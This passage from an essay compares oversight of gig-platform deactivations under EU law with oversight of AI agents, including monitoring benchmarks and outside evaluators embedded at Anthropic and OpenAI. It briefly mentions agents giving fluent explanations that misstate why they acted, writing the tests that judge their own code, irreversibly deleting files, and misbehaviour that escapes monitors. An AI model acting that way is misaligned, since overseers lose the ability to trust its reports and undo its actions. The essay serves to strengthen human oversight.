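Most of the platform software in these disputes applies fixed rules or scores to one kind of decision. Uber's McFly rule counted suspicious logins and failed photo checks, so anyone who knew the rule and had the records could check whether Uber had applied it correctly. An AI agent chooses from a wide range of actions and may do the same task differently the next day. The four Uber deactivations were some evidence of how the company treated other drivers because they followed one standard procedure. An agent may have no such procedure, so four of its actions would be much weaker evidence about the rest of its work.

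An agent built on a language model can also write a plausible reason for almost anything it does, and that reason may not describe what produced the action. A busy reviewer can more easily stop investigating after reading a fluent explanation of why the driver must be guilty than after seeing a bare fraud flag. The right to an explanation is therefore less useful when an agent makes the decision, unless the explanation includes evidence that the person affected can check, such as the date of the trip or the original photo.

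*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can independently see what the system is doing, but that designers currently build agents that control how their own work is presented. Uber's fraud reviewers had a similar problem if they saw only the company's data. Software developers use tests as a partial substitute for an independent view. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that developers who have trouble reviewing an agent's code sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Tests are independent evidence if a person wrote them beforehand, but they are less reassuring if the agent wrote both the tests and the code.

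Agents have an advantage over fraud software because their developers can record every command and result. Drivers spent years in court trying to get comparable records. But nobody wants to read an agent's whole record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring tools can search a long record for important choices the user never saw and point to the evidence for each one. One such choice is an assumption the agent made because its instructions were incomplete. A tool that did this reliably would let a reviewer check a few specific actions instead of trusting the agent's summary.

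The most important difference is that a driver notices losing an account. If an agent makes a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet, its user and the people affected by the error may never find out. If people notice and contest one agent error in a hundred, even a perfect appeals system corrects only 1% of the errors. Free representation and a neutral arbitrator helped many drivers in Seattle, but people can use them only if they know about the error.

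Appeals would still be useful where an agent makes a decision about a person who learns the result, such as whether to close an account or refuse a refund. Platforms show some signs of moving in this direction. Uber's privacy notice allows for generative AI in misconduct investigations, and some deactivated drivers have reported dealing with AI chatbots, but neither fact shows that an agent decides appeals. If an agent did decide them, a driver could present a dashcam recording to an agent that had already read the software's accusation, and the platform would need to show that the agent could reach a different conclusion from the software.

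Whether review happens before or after an action sometimes matters more for agents than for gig platforms. A platform can restore a deactivated account, although the driver may not recover the lost income. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, no later review can reverse that, so a person should approve such actions first. When actions are easy to undo, it makes more sense to let the agent continue and check a sample afterwards, which takes less of the reviewer's attention.

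The lesson from Amsterdam about evidence applies to AI agents almost unchanged. A company that says a person approves its agent's important actions should be able to show that the person sometimes rejects them. The company can test reviewers with planted mistakes more easily for agents than for deactivations, because it can use practice tasks that don't affect anyone's livelihood.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

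The EU's AI Act has a rule about this kind of oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults or unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
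- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias by name, but awareness is probably the weakest remedy for it. A reviewer with 58 seconds per case can know about automation bias and still have no time to open the trip records. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each review or require anyone to measure how often the overseers disagree with the system. It also doesn't require a person to make each decision, whereas the Platform Work Directive does for deactivations. A platform could satisfy much of Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a training course.

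The Act classifies systems mainly by what organisations use them for, so being an agent doesn't in itself make a system high-risk. The employment category, which includes self-employed work, covers software meant for decisions about hiring, promotion or ending a working relationship, and for allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. Deactivation software would normally fall within this category, and so would an agent that decided drivers' appeals.

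These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for employment systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers all the obligations for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act, so the oversight rule is delayed along with others, such as those on record-keeping and accuracy.

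For the next year, a courier in one of the four countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive has the right to have a human make decisions about their account, while an office worker whose employer uses similar software has to rely mostly on the GDPR and national employment law.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Many people never notice an agent's errors, so oversight of agents has to depend more on outsiders who examine the developer's own records. In late 2026, two leading developers began giving such outsiders access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and have access similar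 to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project involving a handful of models and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these projects but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

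These arrangements are much faster than a regulator's investigation. METR published an assessment of Anthropic three weeks after the October announcement, whereas the French drivers waited six years for the fine over automated deactivations. Evaluators can also study a model during training, before it can harm anyone outside the company.

AI companies chose to admit their outside evaluators. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside the institutions they supervise, EconoTimes reports. But bank examiners have legal powers, as do data protection authorities, which can demand information from an unwilling platform. The Italian authority could also order Foodinho to change its system. METR and Transluce can publish what they find, but they can't order a developer to fix it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations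 may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

Confidentiality causes the same difficulty here as in the drivers' cases. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

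Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a court or regulator decides disputes over trade secrets, whereas Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories of sensitive information. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Regulators aren't always more open, though. The Dutch authority, for example, announced its fine against Uber without publishing the full decision.

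OpenAI's terms restrict publication in other ways. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which is a useful protection because readers can then draw their own conclusions, much as the Australian tribunal did when Uber's reviewers failed to give evidence.

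Evaluators' funding is another concern. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. For its pilot, Transluce accepts computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment. Like Uber's funding of the Independent Drivers Guild in New York, company funding of evaluators gives outsiders a reason to want the underlying cases as well as the totals, even though it doesn't make the results false.

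METR's planned work at OpenAI may come closest to filling the largest gap in the evidence on deactivations, which is wrongful deactivations that nobody contested. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will have access to records from the company's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within that run. It will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. No regulator has published a comparable search of a platform's files.
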